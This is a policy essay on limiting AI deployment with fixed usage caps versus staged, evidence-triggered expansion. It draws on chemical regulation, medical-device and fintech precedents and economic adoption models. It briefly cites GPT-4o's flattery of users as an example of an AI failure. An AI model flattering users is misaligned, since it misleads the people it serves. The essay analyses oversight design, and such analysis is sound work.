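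Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then test it for such risks and report serious incidents. One criterion is the model's reach. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

These thresholds spare small companies expensive duties, but they also let a service grow to the threshold before anyone requires the evidence. If a failure harms one user in a million each month, a platform with 45 million users is harming about 45 people a month by the time its extra duties begin.

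## Fixed caps and evidence-triggered expansion compared

A regulator can limit a service's growth with a fixed cap or with one that rises as evidence comes in. Suppose an AI system fails either once in 100,000 queries or once in 100 million, and nobody knows which. Under the fixed cap, the developer stops after a million queries, regardless of how many failures occur. Under the rising cap, the developer runs stages of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million queries. It checks for failures at the end of each stage and ends the deployment if there were any.

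The ramp's expected number of failures is the sum of the failures expected in each stage, each multiplied by the chance of reaching that stage. At the high failure rate, the first stage always runs and produces 0.1 failures on average. The second has a 90% chance of running and would produce one. The third has a 33% chance of running and would produce ten, and the fourth almost never runs. The total is 0.1 + 0.9 + 3.3, or about 4.3.

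| Failure rate | Policy | Expected queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Fixed cap | 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Ramp | 430,000 | 4.3 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | Fixed cap | 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | Ramp | 100 million | 1.0 | 67% |

If failures are recoverable, the ramp is usually better. It causes fewer than half as many failures if the system is bad, and delivers about 100 times as much service if the system is good, in exchange for about one failure.

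Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs compared with the value of a query. At the high rate, the system does more harm than good if a failure costs more than 100,000 queries are worth, so it is better to permit less use, as the ramp does. At the low rate, the system does more good than harm if a failure costs less than 100 million queries are worth, and the ramp permits more use. If a query is worth one cent, the ramp is therefore better than the fixed cap at both rates when a failure costs between $1,000 and $1 million, and the developer can choose it without knowing how likely each rate is.

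If a single failure is unrecoverable, the fixed cap is better at the low rate, with a 1% chance of disaster compared with 67% under evidence-triggered expansion. At the high rate, both policies almost certainly fail. Limiting the risk to 1% at that rate would require a cap of 1,000 queries, so the million-query cap is safe only if other evidence has already ruled out the high rate.

The ramp produces fewer than five failures on average for any true failure rate up to one in 10,000, not just these two. At one in 10,000, the fixed cap produces an average of 100.

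A developer can combine the two policies by running the million queries in stages of 10,000, 100,000 and 890,000 and stopping after any stage with a failure. This lowers the expected number of failures from ten to four at the high rate. It makes little difference at the low rate. Much of the ramp's advantage at the high rate therefore comes from stopping after failures, which a developer can also do under a fixed cap.

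### Changing the odds

The choice gets harder when failures cost so much that only their number matters. The comparison then depends on how likely the high rate is:

| Chance of the high rate | Expected failures, fixed cap | Expected failures, ramp | Chance of any failure, fixed cap | Chance of any failure, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11% | 70% |
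| 50% | 5.0 | 2.7 | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 90% | 97% |

The fixed cap produces fewer failures than the ramp only if the chance of the high rate is below about 15%. If a failure would be unrecoverable, the fixed cap is always safer, but its advantage shrinks as the high rate becomes more likely. If the chance of the high rate is 50%, no sensible developer would run even the million queries.

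### Late and missed failures

The ramp depends on finding failures before the next stage starts. If they come to light one stage late, the second stage runs whatever happened in the first, the third depends only on the first, and so on. Each stage is ten times as large as the one before, so each stage of delay multiplies the number of failures by about ten:

| When failures come to light | Expected failures at the high rate |
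|---|---|
| At the end of the same stage | 4.3 |
| One stage later | 43 |
| Two stages later | 430 |

The fixed cap still produces ten failures, so a one-stage delay in detecting failures is enough to make the ramp worse than the cap at the high rate. If each stage lasts a week and failures take up to a week to surface, the developer can fix this by pausing for a week after each of the first four stages. The ramp then takes nine weeks instead of five, but the extra four weeks are well worth it to avoid about 39 failures.

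Waiting doesn't help with failures that nobody ever notices. If the developer detects only one failure in ten, the ramp again produces 43 failures at the high rate, because deployment expands as if the failure rate were a tenth of its true value.

### Volume triggers in chemical law

Chemical regulators have long experience with limits of this kind, using the amount a company produces as a measure of exposure. An American company generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, found that companies generally didn't test new chemicals for toxicity before notifying EPA, so the agency predicted their danger by comparing them with similar molecules. A company's production estimate could also change substantially after the review. EPA required a new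 notice for only a small percentage of chemicals, so production of a chemical could grow greatly without a second review.

EPA can prevent this with a volume trigger. Its template for orders under the Toxic Substances Control Act, *TSCA Section 5 Order for a New Chemical Substance* (2024), forbids a company from making more than a set cumulative amount of a chemical until it has submitted the reports and data from specified tests. Until then, the company has to report its cumulative production at regular intervals. The template also offers the option of a fixed annual limit. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer at ten million queries until it had submitted the results of a particular test.

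The template's trigger is the submission of results, with no pass mark, so a company with bad results could exceed the limit unless EPA stepped in. If EPA decides that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, the company has to stop making it or comply with new conditions. If the test data turn out to be invalid, production has to stay within the limit unless EPA gives written permission to exceed it.

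Scale alone can be a reason to require tests of a chemical, even if nothing suggests that it is dangerous. EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* describes numeric guidelines for this that the agency has had since 1988. They apply to new chemicals with an expected production of at least 100,000 kilograms a year, and one of the exposure criteria is more than 1,000 exposed workers. One purpose of the tests is to confirm or refute a prediction that the risk is low. The same reasoning applies to AI, since the same error in an estimated failure rate does a thousand times as much harm at a billion queries as at a million.

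The European Union's chemical law, REACH, requires a company to register a chemical once it makes or imports one tonne a year, and to provide more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, according to AgencyIQ's *REACH revision status report*. The ramp above uses the same tenfold steps. But at 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the company has to submit a proposal and a timetable for the additional information, so exposure can grow before the results arrive.

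The thresholds also apply to each company separately. Ten companies that each make nine tonnes of the same chemical produce 90 tonnes in total, but none reaches the 10-tonne threshold. Similarly, if an AI regulator set a separate cap for each company that offers an open-weight model, total use of the model could far exceed the cap.

Setting the lowest thresholds is difficult because small producers can least afford tests. The European Chemicals Agency's guide *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives the example of a company that makes less than ten tonnes and needs only the most basic set of data, plus any other relevant information it already has. AgencyIQ reports that the European Commission now plans to require more data in the low and middle tonnage bands.

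### Limits on patients and customers

The FDA can give "staged approval" to a study of a new medical device. The company may start with a limited number of patients while it answers the agency's remaining questions, and enrol the others once the agency is satisfied. The limit mainly reduces how many people are exposed to the risk before those questions are answered. If the first 20 patients suffer no serious harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is still 14%. The decision to continue therefore has to depend partly on the company's answers, such as results from laboratory tests of the device.

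Financial regulators can limit the possible loss more directly by capping the money at stake. In 2016 the Australian regulator, ASIC, introduced an exemption that let companies test certain financial services for 12 months without a licence. Each company could have at most 100 retail customers, and its customers' total exposure could not exceed five million Australian dollars.

A cap on the money at stake limits financial loss even if the failure rate is unknown. For example, a developer could offer an AI payment agent to 1,000 customers, with a spending limit of $500 each enforced by the bank. If the agent failed every customer, it could misspend at most $500,000. The cap doesn't limit other harm, such as leaking customers' account details.

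### When economists would wait

Chemical and device regulators let use grow while tests fill the gaps in their knowledge. Economists who have tried to calculate how fast use should grow disagree about whether society's ability to keep learning is a reason to adopt AI more slowly or more quickly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster, after which some sectors would be unable to switch back.

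A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In the simplest version of the model, this means

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. The current probability that a disaster will happen is μ, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, the damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is the total value the sector would lose if it couldn't switch back.

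As years pass without a disaster, μ, the estimated chance of one, falls. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. The chance falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40. If disaster struck, half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new technology grows by 2.6%, all sectors should have switched after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, the full switch should take almost 60 years.

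A better technology should take longer to spread when the damage it could cause is large, because that damage grows along with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years of delay matter less than avoiding a permanent loss. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should speed up adoption.

The wait is also partly due to the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under the formula above, even the least dangerous sector shouldn't switch for about 18 years at 2.6% growth, or nine years at 3.8%. An AI system that is already much more productive than the alternative would justify an earlier start.

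The most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. Gans's model has two periods, and the regulator chooses the level of adoption in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who adopt it.

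Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, but does damage of 3 if AI is harmful. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and laboratory tests have a 50% chance of revealing any harm. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

| How the regulator learns | Can adoption be reversed? | 30% chance that AI is harmful | 35% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | 100% | 0% |
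| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 59% | 46% |

(The algebra in the 2024 draft contains some slips, so these figures come from maximising its payoff formulas directly.)

At a 35% chance of harm, AI does more harm than good on average, so a regulator who can't learn whether it is harmful should reject it. If adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, the regulator should allow AI anyway. The expected loss in the first period is 0.05, but AI has a 65% chance of being harmless and bringing a benefit in the second period. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should allow some use, because otherwise nobody will find out whether AI is safe.

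Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait reappears in the third row, where the information comes from tests and mistakes are irreversible. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, and Gans acknowledges that irreversible harm is a reason for caution. Most of the disagreement between Gans and the other two is therefore about where the evidence comes from.

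Evidence about AI failures comes from both tests and use. OpenAI could have found GPT-4o's flattery before release by checking a few conversations, while Waymo's problem with freeway closures appeared on real roads. But learning from use doesn't usually require full adoption, which favours starting early on a small scale. When failures are independent and people notice them, the chance of discovering the harm levels off long before full adoption, whereas Gans assumes that it doubles when the number of users doubles. In the two-rate example, a million queries are practically certain to reveal the high failure rate, so another 99 million would add about 990 failures and almost no information.

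Acemoglu and Lensman also show that developers may expand too fast if left alone, because a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology before it should. They prove that, under their assumptions, a regulator can improve on this by barring the most dangerous uses until a set date and leaving the others unrestricted. Such a ban is a fixed cap of zero with an expiry date. The regulator has to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, but doesn't have to measure a failure rate.

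### The case for a fixed cap

A regulator can check a fixed cap by counting queries, customers or vehicles, without agreeing with the company on what counts as a failure. The company also has no reason to hide failures to get a higher cap, because its cap doesn't depend on them. And when a company asks for an exception, officials can refuse without first winning an argument about statistics.

The number chosen for a fixed cap is often arbitrary. EPA had a lighter procedure for chemicals made in quantities of up to 1,000 kilograms a year. In 1995 it raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms, which didn't make any chemical safer. A cap can also remain in force long after people have forgotten the reason for it, as with the limit of 2,500 vehicles that Congress set in 1972 and NHTSA still applies to robotaxis.

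A cap that is too low also deprives people of the benefits of a safe system. At the low failure rate, the fixed cap results in about one fewer failure than the ramp, but also more than 99 million fewer queries. Li and colleagues point out that even small delays can be expensive for a company that releases thousands of features a year. Some of the benefits may be lost before a product exists. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law.

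People who can't use a capped service may also go to a less careful provider. Suppose a rival's system fails once in a million queries, 100 times the capped system's low rate. If 1% of the 99 million queries turned away go to the rival, its system will fail about once, which cancels the cap's benefit. If half go there, it will fail about 50 times.

Any developer can argue that a cap on its system drives users to a more dangerous rival, even if its own system is the more dangerous one. If the capped system fails once in 100,000 queries and the rival fails less often, each query that moves to the rival makes people safer. Before raising a cap for this reason, a regulator would need comparable failure rates for both systems and some evidence of where users go. The regulator could also avoid most of the problem by applying the same rules to every provider.

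### The case for evidence-triggered expansion

Evidence-triggered expansion lets developers deploy safe systems more widely and gives them a reason to gather evidence. A fixed cap gives a developer no reward for making its system ten times safer. The weaknesses of a trigger come from the people who count the failures, set the threshold and decide whether to expand deployment.

The developer has a strong reason to under-report failures. If the ramp's fourth stage produces one failure, reporting it means giving up the fifth stage, which is 90% of the planned service. A regulator can reduce this temptation by allowing a few recoverable failures, as under a harm budget, and by making the penalty for hiding a failure larger than the value of the next stage.

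Regulators also have to check the reports. In 2009 EPA ordered the chemical company DuPont to capture or recycle 99% of the emissions of two new chemicals used to make GenX, a group of long-lasting industrial compounds. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) found that until June 2017, EPA had checked compliance only by reviewing information from the manufacturer. EPA first inspected the plant after local media reported GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, and the regional inspectors hadn't known the order existed. A later notice of violation didn't list any breach of the order at that plant, so false reporting wasn't proven, but for eight years EPA had no independent way to detect it.

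Thresholds can be weak because companies help to set them. EPA negotiates most of its orders for new chemicals with the company involved, according to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*. A weak threshold can also look strict, as the ramp's first stage does, even though the bad system usually passes it.

A trigger may even allow expansion by default, when nobody has made a decision. The original 1976 law on new chemicals didn't require EPA to review each one or make an affirmative finding about its safety, as the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2020) pointed out. If the agency did nothing during the notice period, the company could start production. Congress changed this in 2016, and a later rule made low-volume exemptions depend on EPA's approval too (EPA, 2025). Software releases can also expand by default. Li and colleagues mention that Apple's App Store can release an update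 in phases on a fixed seven-day schedule.

Automatic approval protects companies from a regulator that never decides, as happened for years with petitions for driverless cars. A deadline for the regulator can provide some of the same protection. If the regulator misses it, the cap stays where it is, but the regulator has to publish its reasons and the company can appeal.

### A combined rule

A combined rule can use a fixed ceiling against unrecoverable failures and evidence-triggered expansion below it:

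1. The regulator sets a ceiling from the worst credible harm. For an unrecoverable failure, this is the accepted probability divided by the highest failure rate that experts can't rule out. A clean record below the ceiling isn't enough to raise it. The developer needs new evidence about that particular failure, and the regulator reviews the ceiling every year so that it doesn't outlast its reason.
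2. Before each stage, the developer and regulator write down which failures count, how many they will tolerate and how many answers someone has to check. The RTS,S pilots named the problems to look for in this way, and ETOPS has a numeric threshold for engine shutdowns. Submitting the results isn't enough, and the cap stays in place until the regulator approves the next one.
3. The developer waits between stages for at least as long as failures take to surface, plus the time needed to check the results.
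4. People who don't gain from the expansion count the failures. The regulator gives them planted failures to find, and reduces the next stage in proportion to the share they miss.
5. If failures exceed the tolerated number, the cap immediately returns to the level of the last stage that passed. The developer has to repair the system and pass again from there. After a near miss that could have been unrecoverable, the use in question stops completely until someone has found the cause.

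Suppose the system from the two-rate example can also cause an unrecoverable failure, and experts agree that this happens at most once in a billion queries. If the regulator accepts a 1% chance of it, the ceiling is 0.01 × 1 billion, or ten million queries. The developer runs the first three stages of the ramp, then a fourth of about 8.9 million queries to reach the ceiling. The combined policy below stops after any stage with an ordinary failure, as the original ramp does:

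| | Fixed cap | Ramp | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary failures at the high rate | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Expected queries at the low rate | 1 million | 100 million | 9.9 million |
| Highest chance of the unrecoverable failure | 0.1% | nearly 10% | 1% |

The combined rule provides almost ten times as much service as the fixed cap if the system is good, and produces fewer than half as many ordinary failures if it is bad. The combined rule provides only a tenth of the ramp's service, because the ceiling stops expansion even though the system may be safe. To expand past the ceiling, the developer could remove the ability that makes the unrecoverable failure possible, or show by other means that that failure's rate is lower.

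The least well-supported number in this rule is the experts' estimated failure rate of one in a billion. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance of the unrecoverable failure under the ceiling is about 10%, so the system would probably complete all ten million queries without one despite the wrong estimate. Bishop and colleagues face the same difficulty with the prior confidence their method uses. The regulator should therefore ask people outside the company to estimate the failure rate, and set the ceiling from the highest estimate backed by a credible argument.
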